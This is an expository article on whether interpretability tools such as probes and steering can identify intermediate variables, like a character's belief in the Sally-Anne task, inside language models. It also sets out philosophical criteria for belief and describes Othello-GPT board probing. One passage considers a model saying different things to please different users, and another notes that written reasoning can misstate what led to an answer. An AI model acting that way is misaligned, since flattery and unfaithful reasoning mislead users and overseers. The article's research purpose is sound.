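# Can interpretability methods identify intermediate variables, such as beliefs, inside language models?

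## Intermediate variables and the false-belief test

The false-belief task is a test from developmental psychology. A child hears a short story. For example, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room, and while she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child then has to say where Sally will look for it when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, since Sally did not see the move. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the task in 1983 to find out when children begin to understand that other people have beliefs and that these beliefs can be wrong. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind.

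Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also pass the test. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2 performed at ceiling, as did the human participants. A system that only reported where things are would answer "box", and some models do make that mistake. According to *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026), GPT-4o Mini got 16% of such questions right, and all its errors named what the container really held. A model that answers "basket" may work out what Sally believes and answer from that, or it may reach the same answer without using her belief. Because the answer alone can't distinguish these possibilities, researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, look at the numbers the model computes between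 the question and the answer.

### How a model gets from text to an answer

Modern large language models are transformers, a design from 2017. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how they work. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks; a common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". It looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts them based on the preceding text. The vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal features if "baseball" appears earlier. Finally, the model turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Given the story and the words "Sally will look for the marble in the", a model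 that passes the test puts most of the probability on "basket".

Each position in the text has its own running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Because layers add to the stream, what an early layer writes can remain available to a much later one. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at the last token can fetch information from the stream at "basket". Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the model that Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examine in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, has 48 layers with 40 heads each, or 1,920 heads.

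A model's activations are the numbers it computes at one layer and one position while processing a particular input. Its parameters, by contrast, are set during training and stay the same for every input. A vector of several thousand activations is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A direction is a line in that space, and a subspace is a small set of dimensions. Researchers often look for a variable in a direction or subspace rather than in a single number. For example, stories in which Sally missed the move might give points further along some direction than stories in which she watched it.

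Experimenters can test a direction by steering, which means adding it to the activations and seeing how the output changes. Sahin and colleagues averaged the residual stream at the last token over false-belief stories and over true-belief stories, and used the difference between the two averages as their direction. They then added it to true-belief stories after layer 41. The heads that fetch the answer had attended mainly to the object's current location, but now attended more to the old one. This shows that adding the direction can change the model's computation, but not that the model relies on the direction in an ordinary run. Adding a large enough vector in a meaningless direction can also change the output, so experimenters compare their results with those from random directions of the same length.

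### What counts as an intermediate variable

An intermediate variable is a quantity that a model computes from its input and then uses to produce its output. For an input *x* and output *y*, the variable takes the value *v* = *g*(*x*), and *y* = *h*(*v*, *r*), where *r* is whatever else in the input matters. In the Sally story, *g* could be the rule "the place where Sally last saw the marble", *r* the question, and *h* the step that turns a place into a word.

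The equation alone is a weak claim, because we can describe almost any program's output in terms of some quantity we choose. The claim about a language model is stronger, because the activations must contain *v* and the model must use *v* to produce its answer. If an experimenter changed the activations to set Sally's belief to "box" without changing the story, the model should answer "box". In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) frame the problem in terms of layers. The first layer represents the input and the last represents the output, and they want to know what the layers in between represent.

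The simplest of several other things that can pass for an intermediate variable is a copied input. Suppose the story contained the sentence "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket." An attention head could carry "basket" from there to the last position, and anyone who inspected that position would find Sally's belief, although the model had not worked it out. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) uses wording to separate copied beliefs from derived ones. "Anna believes the cup is blue" states the belief. If the story mentions only that Anna saw Ben paint the cup blue and missed its later change to red, the model has to derive her belief. Even in the ordinary Sally story, the word "basket" comes straight from the text, so the model would only have to compute which of the two places to name.

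A shortcut is a surface regularity that lets a model answer correctly without representing the variable. The rule "name the place that the story mentions first" always gives "basket", and only a control story, in which Sally stays and watches, reveals whether a model is using it. Steele and colleagues found that small models used such shortcuts. In one of their stories, two characters paint a cup in turn, and an observer sees only one of them. A 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was 87% accurate at naming the colour that the observer had seen, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether the observed painter had acted first or last. On a harder question, about what one character thinks another believes, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 94% when the story mentioned only one colour, which it could copy. When the story mentioned two colours, it scored 28%, below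 the 50% expected from guessing.

Activations also hold information that the model never uses for its answer. Prakash and colleagues point out that a model processes each part of a story without access to the text that follows, so storing information that a later question might require would be useful. For example, the model could well encode that Sally has left the room. A probe, a small classifier trained to predict a variable from activations, might then decode her absence almost perfectly, even if the answer "basket" does not depend on it at all.

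Finally, the probe may compute the belief itself. The activations may separately encode that the marble moved from the basket to the box and that Sally left before the move, without the model ever combining these facts. A sufficiently flexible probe could combine them and output "basket". The researcher would then have an accurate readout of Sally's belief, even though the model never computed it.

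### Sally's belief and the model's own

"Mental state" has two easily confused meanings in this field. It can mean a state that the model attributes to someone else, such as Sally's belief that the marble is in the basket. It can also mean a state of the model itself, namely what the model takes to be true, if it takes anything to be true. The two differ in this story because the marble is in the box, and a competent model can say so.

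If a researcher found a variable inside a model for where Sally thinks the marble is, that would show that the model represents Sally's belief. It would not show that the model has beliefs of its own, since a spreadsheet can have a column for customers' opinions without having any opinions itself. A variable for where the marble is would not show this either, because the marble exists only in the story. Steele and colleagues found internal states that control answers about what a character thinks and others that control answers about reality, but they take no position on whether any of these states is a belief of the model. Philosophers have proposed separate criteria for whether a model has beliefs.

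### Why right answers do not settle the matter

Many different computations can produce the same answer, and there is particular reason to doubt that a model passes false-belief tests by tracking beliefs. Sahin and colleagues note that false-belief stories are common in training text, so a model could have memorised them or learned their general outline. Word statistics may also partly explain the model's answers, a possibility that *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) examines in 41 models.

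Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, compares these failures to those of a machine that answers 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average mark in multiplication would be excellent, but the one failure is more informative because it suggests the machine had memorised its answers.

Ullman looked for failures of this kind in GPT-3.5, starting with two stories that it answered correctly. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. GPT-3.5 assigned 99% probability to Sam believing that the bag holds chocolate. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 assigned 98% probability to John thinking that the cat is in the basket. Ullman then made small changes to the stories that should have made these answers wrong, but GPT-3.5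 kept giving them.

Those results are from 2023, and newer models may have trained on the published stories, so de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new ones on the same principles for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, all of which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. A model earned the full score of 1 only if both its answer and its reasoning were right. The last column shows the average score of the four models.

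| Change to the story | Probability that GPT-3.5 put on the wrong belief (Ullman) | Mean score of four reasoning models on new stories (de Haan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 0.94 |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 0.81 |
| A friend whom Sam trusts has told her what is in the bag | 97% | 0.94 |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 0.88 |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 0.13 |
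| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97% | 0.00 |
| Mark phones John to tell him about the move | 97% | 1.00 |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | no counterpart |

GPT-3.5 was also inconsistent. With the transparent bag, it failed when asked what Sam believed, but when asked which food she was delighted to have found, it favoured popcorn, the right answer. Adding an extra space before one sentence changed that answer to chocolate.

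Newer models no longer make most of these errors, with two exceptions. In one story, where an object sits in plain view on top of a suitcase, Claude described the case in its reasoning summary as "a classic false belief task" and answered that the character would go to the place where he had left the object. Claude seems very much to have applied a template. De Haan and colleagues prefer the explanation that the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the scene. Earlier work on the transparent bag gives their view some support. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, concluded that models often failed because they did not infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann report that spelling out such implications removes many of the errors. If so, the errors came from poor knowledge of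 plastic bags, and the models may have handled the belief itself correctly.

People also struggle with altered stories of this type. Strachan and colleagues gave them to 757 participants, who failed on half of the alterations. We would not conclude from this that adults lack a theory of mind, and it seems fair to apply the same caution to models. A wrong answer on an altered story is weak evidence that a model computes no beliefs, just as a right answer on the original is weak evidence that it does.

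Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, searched systematically for failures. Their program builds stories from simple actions, such as entering a room, moving an object, passing on news or watching in secret. It updates a record of each character's beliefs after every action, so it can produce the right answers without a language model. It then searches for stories that the model under test gets wrong, extending them three actions at a time. On the worst of 18 story types for each model, GPT-4o scored 9% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0%. These are the lowest results from a search designed to find failures, and both models date from 2024. On a random sample of questions from the stories generated against each model, GPT-4o scored 61% and Llama 57%.

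The stories seem sound, since 99% of the expected answers matched a human check. But about half of the questions have the same answer whichever character they are about, so they don't require tracking each character's beliefs separately, and the models did worse on these. GPT-4o answered 37% of them correctly, compared with 58% of the questions whose answers could differ between characters. Much of its difficulty evidently came from keeping track of where things were.

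Current models do much better on simple questions about belief. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 assigned about 100% probability to the container that matched the character's belief, whereas GPT-4o-mini had assigned it between 12% and 35%. More demanding stories still cause errors. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models on stories that involve deception, inattention and late arrivals. When the models had to answer directly what one character believes, GPT-6 Sol was right 92% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 was right 69.5% of the time. The mean for all four models was 73.5%. Prompting them to reason step by step raised the mean to about 90% on the prose versions of the stories.

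Accuracy drops steeply when beliefs are nested, as in a question about where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. At that depth, the four models averaged 20% when answering directly. Human participants, who could not reread the stories, scored 6.7%.

You and colleagues also checked how much reasoning about nested beliefs older tests required. Hi-ToM, a test published in 2023, has 120 questions with four layers of belief, but only three of them have layers that each depend on a different event in the story. For 85% of the 120, the right answer was also the answer to a question with fewer layers, or was the object's final location.

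## What would make an internal state count as a representation or a belief

To identify beliefs inside a model, researchers need to know what would count as one. In machine learning, people often call any set of activations a "representation", and in that sense a model represents everything it processes. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more narrowly, for an internal state that stands for some feature of the world or of the input and that helps to explain what the system does. On some accounts, beliefs are a special kind of representation, while on others a belief doesn't have to be any particular internal state.

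### When activations represent something

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

Information here is a statistical quantity. If *Z* is the property and *h* the activations, the information that *h* carries about *Z* is

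*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*),

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about *Z* beforehand and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains once *h* is known. If Sally is equally likely to believe "basket" or "box", *H*(*Z*) is one bit. Activations that settle the matter carry one bit, and unrelated activations carry none. A probe's expected loss (its average penalty for wrong or unsure predictions) can't fall below *H*(*Z* | *h*), so a probe that predicts well shows that the information is there. A probe that fails shows less, because a better one might succeed.

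The information criterion rules out states that affect the answer but don't vary with the property. For example, a model might have a state that makes it name a container rather than a person. Removing that state would ruin the answer about Sally, but the state would be the same whatever she believed.

Activations can also carry information that was already easy to read from the input. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) therefore adds a condition that Harding's list lacks. It counts a model of the world as "learned" only if no equally simple function could have read that model directly from the input. For example, a linear probe might find countries and their capitals in a network whose inputs are counts of which words occur together. Those counts already contain such relations in roughly linear form, so the probe reveals little about what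 the network computed.

Harding's use criterion rules out information that is present in the activations but doesn't affect the output. To test it, an experimenter reduces the information about one property, leaves everything else alone and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, a model given "the man with the children" might put 99% probability on "is" and 1% on "are". If removing the information about singular and plural moves the model to 50% each, it was using that information. If the model instead moves to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its performance may have dropped, but it still predicts a singular verb, so the experimenter has evidently disturbed something else.

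Removing information this cleanly is hard. Harding asks that the information shrink for every plausible probe, because nobody knows exactly how the later layers use the activations. An experimenter can train only a few probes. The same activations also carry information about many other properties, so an edit meant to erase Sally's belief might also erase which place the story mentioned first, and the answer would then change for the wrong reason. Experimenters can check the properties they have thought of and, as with steering, compare their edit with random ones. Harding presents the full test as an ideal that real experiments approach to varying degrees, so the evidence that a state represents something is also a matter of degree.

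The misrepresentation criterion separates being wrong about a property from having no information about it. It also rules out interpretations that could never be wrong. If researchers defined the meaning of a state as "whatever stories produce it", no story could produce it by mistake, and the state could never explain a wrong answer. Harding imagines BERT, an older language model, judging "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If that explanation is right, changing the relevant activations to represent "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

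Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps modified versions of the information and use requirements but objects to two parts of this account. On Harding's definition, a state represents something only relative to a particular task. Yetman points out that owning a map of Toronto helps to explain how someone gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but also how they get between any other two points in the city. Yetman's conditions therefore refer to all behaviour related to a feature, and require this behaviour to survive small changes in the circumstances. This seems an improvement for our purposes. A state that represents Sally's belief should affect the model's answers about where she will look, what she will say and whether the empty basket will surprise her. A state that controls only the answer to "Where will Sally look?" might only be a plan to write "basket".

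Yetman also objects to the misrepresentation criterion. Harding includes it because correct representations should help explain success, and incorrect ones failure. Yetman's objection is that whether a representation leads to success depends on how the rest of the system uses it. A perfect map leads people astray if they hold it the wrong way round, and a map that shows only the highways correctly is good enough for a driver who stays on them.

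The examples are sound, but they count more against Harding's test than against the criterion. The criterion requires only that error be possible, and a map can be wrong about side streets even if the driver never notices. Harding also accepts that some errors don't harm performance. The map examples show that correcting a state may not improve the answer, so an experimenter who sees no improvement can't conclude that the state was right or that it represented nothing.

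### Four criteria for belief

Harding's criteria apply to any property, including whether a noun is plural. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what it would take for a model to have beliefs of its own. They look for an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false, or with a level of confidence, and that the model uses in working out what to write. They propose four criteria for such a tag: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. One can imagine a model that fails any one of these but meets the other three, which helps show what each criterion adds.

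**Accuracy** requires the tag to be mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, because true beliefs should be part of why the model performs well. If the tag gives levels of confidence, they should score well under a rule that rewards honest probabilities. A model trained only on a huge and consistent body of falsehoods could have a tag that was coherent, worked the same way for every subject and guided everything the model wrote, but the tag would still fail the accuracy test. It seems natural to say that this model has false beliefs, not that it has none. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that asking whether beliefs are reasonable given the training data might be more appealing in philosophy, but they choose accuracy because truth is much easier to test. Their criterion is better read as a way to find beliefs in models with ordinary training than as a definition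 of belief.

**Coherence** requires the tags to be consistent with one another. They should roughly obey the rules of logic or probability, stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". A tag that gave 90% confidence to both "The Milky Way has an even number of stars" and "The Milky Way has an odd number of stars" would be incoherent, because the two should add up to 100%. Tests of accuracy would not detect this, since nobody knows which sentence is true, so a tag could be right about every settled fact and still be incoherent.

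**Uniformity** requires that the same way of decoding the tag work across subjects. A model might store truth along a single direction, with true sentences about cities at one end and true sentences about numbers at the other, and later layers might read both correctly. The tag would be accurate and coherent, and the model would be using it, but a probe trained on cities would get the numbers backwards. Herrmann and Levinstein call this criterion pragmatic. They accept that such a model tracks the truth in some sense, but researchers could not train a probe on a subject where they know the answers and use it to learn what the model believes about a new one.

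**Use** requires the model to rely on the tag as a person relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple on a rainy day. If an experimenter pushed the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", the model should recommend the newspaper. If it still recommended the umbrella, and similar edits for other sentences also had no effect, the tag might meet every other requirement and still go unused.

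This kind of use is harder to test than the use of grammatical number. If we change "people" from plural to singular, we know that "is" should become more likely. But the effect we should expect from changing a belief also depends on what the model is trying to achieve. A model trying to inform and one trying to deceive would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write different things.

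Herrmann and Levinstein say that a state can meet each criterion to some degree, and that the more fully it meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief. People's beliefs aren't perfectly consistent, but describing people as having beliefs still helps us understand them. Uniformity, for example, could range from a single direction for the truth of every sentence to no common direction even within a narrow subject, and they expect real models to fall somewhere in between. How uniform a representation looks also depends on the available methods. A representation that seems to vary irregularly between types of sentence might turn out to follow a usable pattern if researchers learned where in the network to look for each type.

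Researchers need several criteria because each is weak alone. Well-established facts make good test questions, but with them it is hard to tell whether a probe detects "true", "true and easy to verify online" or "believed by most Westerners", because these largely overlap. Some probes that seemed to detect truth have failed on sentences containing "not".

All of this concerns what the model itself represents as true. A variable for Sally's belief should not reliably mark what is true, because in a false-belief story its value must be "basket" while the marble is in the box. It could still meet all of Harding's criteria, because it could carry information about what Sally believes, the model could use it to answer, and it could sometimes misrepresent her belief.

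### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

A researcher who finds active directions for "Sally", "marble" and "basket" has found representations of concepts, but not yet of the proposition that Sally believes. A proposition, such as "the marble is in the basket", is made up of concepts and can be true or false. Chalmers (2025) draws this distinction in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could be active in a system that represents "kill humans" and also in one that represents "don't kill humans". Likewise, the concepts in the Sally story would be active whether the model represented that she thinks the marble is in the basket or that she knows it has gone.

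Chalmers discusses an example in which researchers found a feature (here, a direction in the activations) in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When they amplified the feature, Claude talked obsessively about the bridge. This is good evidence that Claude had a concept of the bridge, though other bridges could also activate the feature. It doesn't show whether Claude represented the bridge as long, red or closed for repairs. To identify a proposition, a method also has to determine which concepts go together. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues in which one probe identifies names, another identifies countries, and a third determines which name belongs with which country. Together, the probes can recover a statement such as "Greg lives in Italy".

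Identifying a proposition that a system represents leaves open what attitude the system takes toward it. The system can believe the proposition, want it to be true, give it a probability or suppose it for the sake of argument. These attitudes lead to very different behaviour, even when the proposition is the same. Chalmers points out that an AI system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different state from one that has a war as its goal. A probe that detects the proposition "there is a war" might respond in both cases.

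The same distinction helps with the Sally example. A model that passes the test may well treat the proposition "Sally believes that the marble is in the basket" as true within the story, which is something like believing it. The model has no such attitude to the shorter proposition "the marble is in the basket". A probe labelled "belief" might be detecting either Sally's attitude or the model's, and researchers can tell which only by using stories in which the two differ.

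Chalmers also separates beliefs that are active at a given moment from beliefs that someone merely holds. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, held beliefs would be in the parameters and active ones in the activations. Anything a model infers about Sally while reading a new story can only be an active belief.

The long-term aim that Chalmers proposes is "thought logging", a system that would list all of a model's important attitudes as they change over time. For a model playing chess, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgment with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move. Producing such a log would require a method that

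- recovers whole propositions, including ones that nobody thought to look for,
- identifies the attitude to each proposition, such as belief or desire, and
- selects what to record, since anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*.

Existing methods each provide part of this. Standard probes find only the propositions researchers trained them on, and the training requires known answers. Methods that discover features automatically can find unexpected ones, but these are mostly concepts rather than propositions. A model's written chain of reasoning consists of propositions, but it can leave out or misstate what led to the answer. Chalmers expects the work to take decades.

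### From an internal state to "the model believes it"

Reports of experiments sometimes pass quickly from a successful probe and a successful intervention to a statement about what the model believes. Written out in full for some proposition *P*, such as "Paris is in France", the argument has five premises:

1. The model has an internal state that carries information about whether *P* is true.
2. The model uses that information to produce its output.
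3. If a model has such a state and uses it in this way, the state represents *P*.
4. The model treats *P* as true, and not as a goal, a supposition or someone else's opinion.
5. Any system that represents *P* and treats it as true believes *P*.

It follows that the model believes *P*.

It is easy to show that an internal state carries information about something, but this alone does little to show that the state represents it. Yetman notes that a map of Toronto also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Nobody would say that the map represents the ink, because people who find their way with the map don't use that information. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the model uses the information. Only an intervention can support this premise, and only to the extent that it leaves other information unchanged.

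Some philosophical theories require more of a representation than that it carries information and the model uses it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, collect five conditions from the literature. Internal states should carry information, cause behaviour, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and result from a process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five. On their account, training is a process of selection because it keeps the settings that reduce a model's errors, much as evolution keeps useful traits.

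Patel and Pavlick tested the condition about structure in an experiment discussed by Yetman and by Goldstein and Levinstein. They gave a GPT model sixty colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among the model's top three guesses 34% of the time. They then rotated the whole colour space, so that each code had a new name but the colours kept their positions relative to one another. The model scored 36%. When they shuffled the names at random, it scored 13%. A memorised list of codes and names would not have helped with the rotated colours, so the model must have used some information about how colours relate. The experiment looked only at the model's answers and doesn't show which internal states produced them.

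Critics object that a system trained only on text has no connection to the things the text is about. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the conversation. When one of the islanders invents a catapult and describes it, they argue, the octopus can't know what the message is about. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view of the octopus, but reply that a clever enough one could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They add that many current models also process images. Whoever is right, the objection has less force for the variables studied in this field. The text of the story determines what Sally believes, so a model can work it out without any contact with real marbles.

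A probe and a single intervention give the least support to the premise that the model treats *P* as true. A model can represent "Paris is in Italy" and use it to continue a novel in which Paris is in Italy. It can use "the marble is in the basket" to answer a question about Sally. In both cases the state carries information and affects the output, but the model doesn't treat the proposition as true of the real world. Showing that it does treat *P* as true requires the kind of evidence Herrmann and Levinstein ask for, from many topics and many kinds of task. In their 2024 paper on ChatGPT, Goldstein and Levinstein judged the evidence for representation strong and the evidence for belief inconclusive.

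The last premise, that representing *P* and treating it as true is enough for believing *P*, depends on what belief is. Representationalists, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, hold that to believe *P* is to have an internal state that represents *P* and plays the right role in reasoning and action. They can accept the premise if "treats it as true" covers everything that role requires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote an estimate that most philosophers of mind probably hold some version of this view, and describe two rival views.

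Dispositionalists hold that to believe *P* is to be inclined to act in certain ways. On Robert Stalnaker's version, people believe *P* if they are inclined to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if *P* and their other beliefs were true. Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs if its behaviour makes sense as the behaviour of a rational agent with those beliefs. Neither view requires a believer to have any particular internal structure. Some dispositionalists, such as Eric Schwitzgebel, hold that belief also requires being disposed to have conscious experiences. On Schwitzgebel's view, a system with the right behaviour and reasoning but no experiences would be a borderline case of a believer.

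These views are plausible because we can know what other people believe without examining their brains. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply them to "language agents", programs that combine a language model with a stored memory and a routine for making plans. In a simulated town called Smallville, one such agent began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and worked their suggestions into its plans. Those conversations are hard to explain without saying that the agent wanted a party and had beliefs about the guests, and for an interpretationist that is enough for it to have had that desire and those beliefs. The agent also stored its observations and goals as English sentences in a memory file. A representationalist could therefore count those sentences as its beliefs, and could read them without probing the model's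 activations.

If belief is a matter of behaviour, a failure to find a variable for *P* wouldn't show that a model lacks the belief, because the model might reach the right behaviour through many scattered computations with no single state in common. Finding the variable wouldn't show that the model has the belief either, unless its behaviour were also stable enough. Goldstein and Levinstein think that instability is potentially the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs and desires, since a slight rewording of a question can lead to very different behaviour. One reply they consider is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the model has stable beliefs but says different things to please different users. The second reply is difficult to test by asking the model more questions, since it predicts that the answers will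 vary. Internal evidence could help, for example if the tag for truth stayed the same while the answers changed. The problem may also have shrunk since 2024, because newer models are much steadier on altered versions of the popcorn story.

Judging by behaviour alone can credit a system with too much. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and that calling this a model of the game would be unhelpful. Dennett can partly avoid this result, because he attributes beliefs only where doing so explains a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. But finding out whether a language model resembles the table would require looking at how the model works.

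Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief require no internal representation, but they look inside the model for practical reasons. We can find out whether a person thinks *P* more likely than *Q* by offering a choice between a dollar if *P* and a dollar if *Q*. A language model can't collect the dollar and may not care about it. But researchers can record every activation in the model, change any of them, and run it again from the same starting point, which no one can do with a person.

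Chalmers suggests that research on language models can continue while philosophers disagree about what counts as a belief. A thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal, in a sense that doesn't require it to have a mind. Chalmers calls such states "generalized propositional attitudes". Researchers can ask whether a language model has such states, what their contents are and how they affect its behaviour.

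## Probes: what reading a variable off the activations shows

The simplest way to look for a variable inside a model is to train a probe to predict it from the model's activations. This requires only labelled inputs and the activations they produce, and researchers have probed for variables ranging from parts of speech to the locations of cities. A good score shows that the variable can be decoded from the activations. It is harder to tell whether the model computed the variable, because the input text may already reveal it or the probe may compute it itself.

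### How to train a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations encode where Sally thinks the marble is. The researcher writes a few thousand stories and labels each one 1 if Sally thinks the marble is in the basket and 0 if she thinks it is in the box. The researcher runs the model on each story and records the activations at one layer and one position, such as the last token after layer 20. The researcher then trains a probe on the activations from perhaps 80% of the stories, without changing the model's parameters, and keeps the rest for testing.

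A standard choice of probe is logistic regression. Given a vector of activations *h*, it computes the probability that the label *y* is 1 as

*P*(*y* = 1 | *h*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*))),

where *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation, and *b* is a constant. To get *w* · *h*, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. If *w* · *h* + *b* comes to 0, the probability of "basket" is 50%. If it comes to 2, the probability is 88%, and if it comes to −2, 12%. Training adjusts *w* and *b* step by step to reduce the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label.

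For a variable with more than two values, the probe uses a separate set of weights to score each value, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For a numerical variable, such as latitude, researchers use linear regression and usually report *R*², the share of the variable's variation that the predictions account for. An *R*² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average.

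The weights *w* define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far each story's activations lie along it. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of activations, so it can't easily combine separate facts, such as when Sally left and when the marble moved. A nonlinear probe, typically a small neural network with one hidden layer, can combine them. Researchers usually train a separate probe for each layer to see where the variable becomes readable.

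### Reading a game board from Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 grid. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. They didn't give the model the rules, the shape of the board or the colours of the discs. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because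 another copy, trained without the quarter of all possible games that begin with one of the four opening moves, still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

The board is a good candidate for an intermediate variable, since the moves so far determine the board and the board determines which moves are legal. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer, only a little better than the rate of about 27% on an untrained copy of the model. Nonlinear probes had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 25% on the untrained copy. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

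The accuracy of linear probes turned out to depend on the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with about 75% with the old ones.

The reason is that a disc's colour depends on a product of two variables, which a linear probe can't compute. Let *m* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black when *m* × *t* = +1 and white when *m* × *t* = −1, and no weighted sum of *m* and *t* gives the right colour in all four cases. If the model stores *m*, its direction for "mine" means "black" on one turn and "white" on the next.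 About half of the squares are empty on average, so a linear probe that recognised the empty ones and guessed the colours of the rest would score about 75%, as the original linear probes did.

The nonlinear probes could do the multiplication. They correctly showed that the board was decodable, but they were partly computing black and white themselves from a variable that the model stores in another form. The difference is small here because anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two forms, but it could matter much more for Sally's belief.

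### Editing the board

Both teams edited the board encoded in the model's activations to test whether the model uses it. Li and colleagues took a game in progress, changed the activations at the last position until the probe's output changed for one square, and let the model continue. The next layer tended to undo an edit made at a single layer, so they repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each missing legal move and each illegal prediction as an error. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12.

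Another 1,000 test cases used boards that no legal game can produce. The edits reduced the average number of errors on these boards from 2.59 to 0.06. The model could not have learned how to respond to these boards from its training games, so it seems to apply something like the rules of Othello to whatever board its activations encode.

Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with steering. They added the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction for a square to the residual stream, and errors fell from 2.723 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02. These results are good evidence that later layers read the board in much the same way as the probe does.

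An accurate probe doesn't guarantee that the model uses the variable being read. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) applied the same tests to smaller models and found that a one-layer model predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Probes read the board from its activations about as well as from the first layer of larger models, but editing the board did not change the predicted moves in the expected way, so the model evidently wasn't using it. A model with four layers and one attention head per layer did use the board. The one-layer model may not have done so because it had no later layers in which to turn a board into moves.

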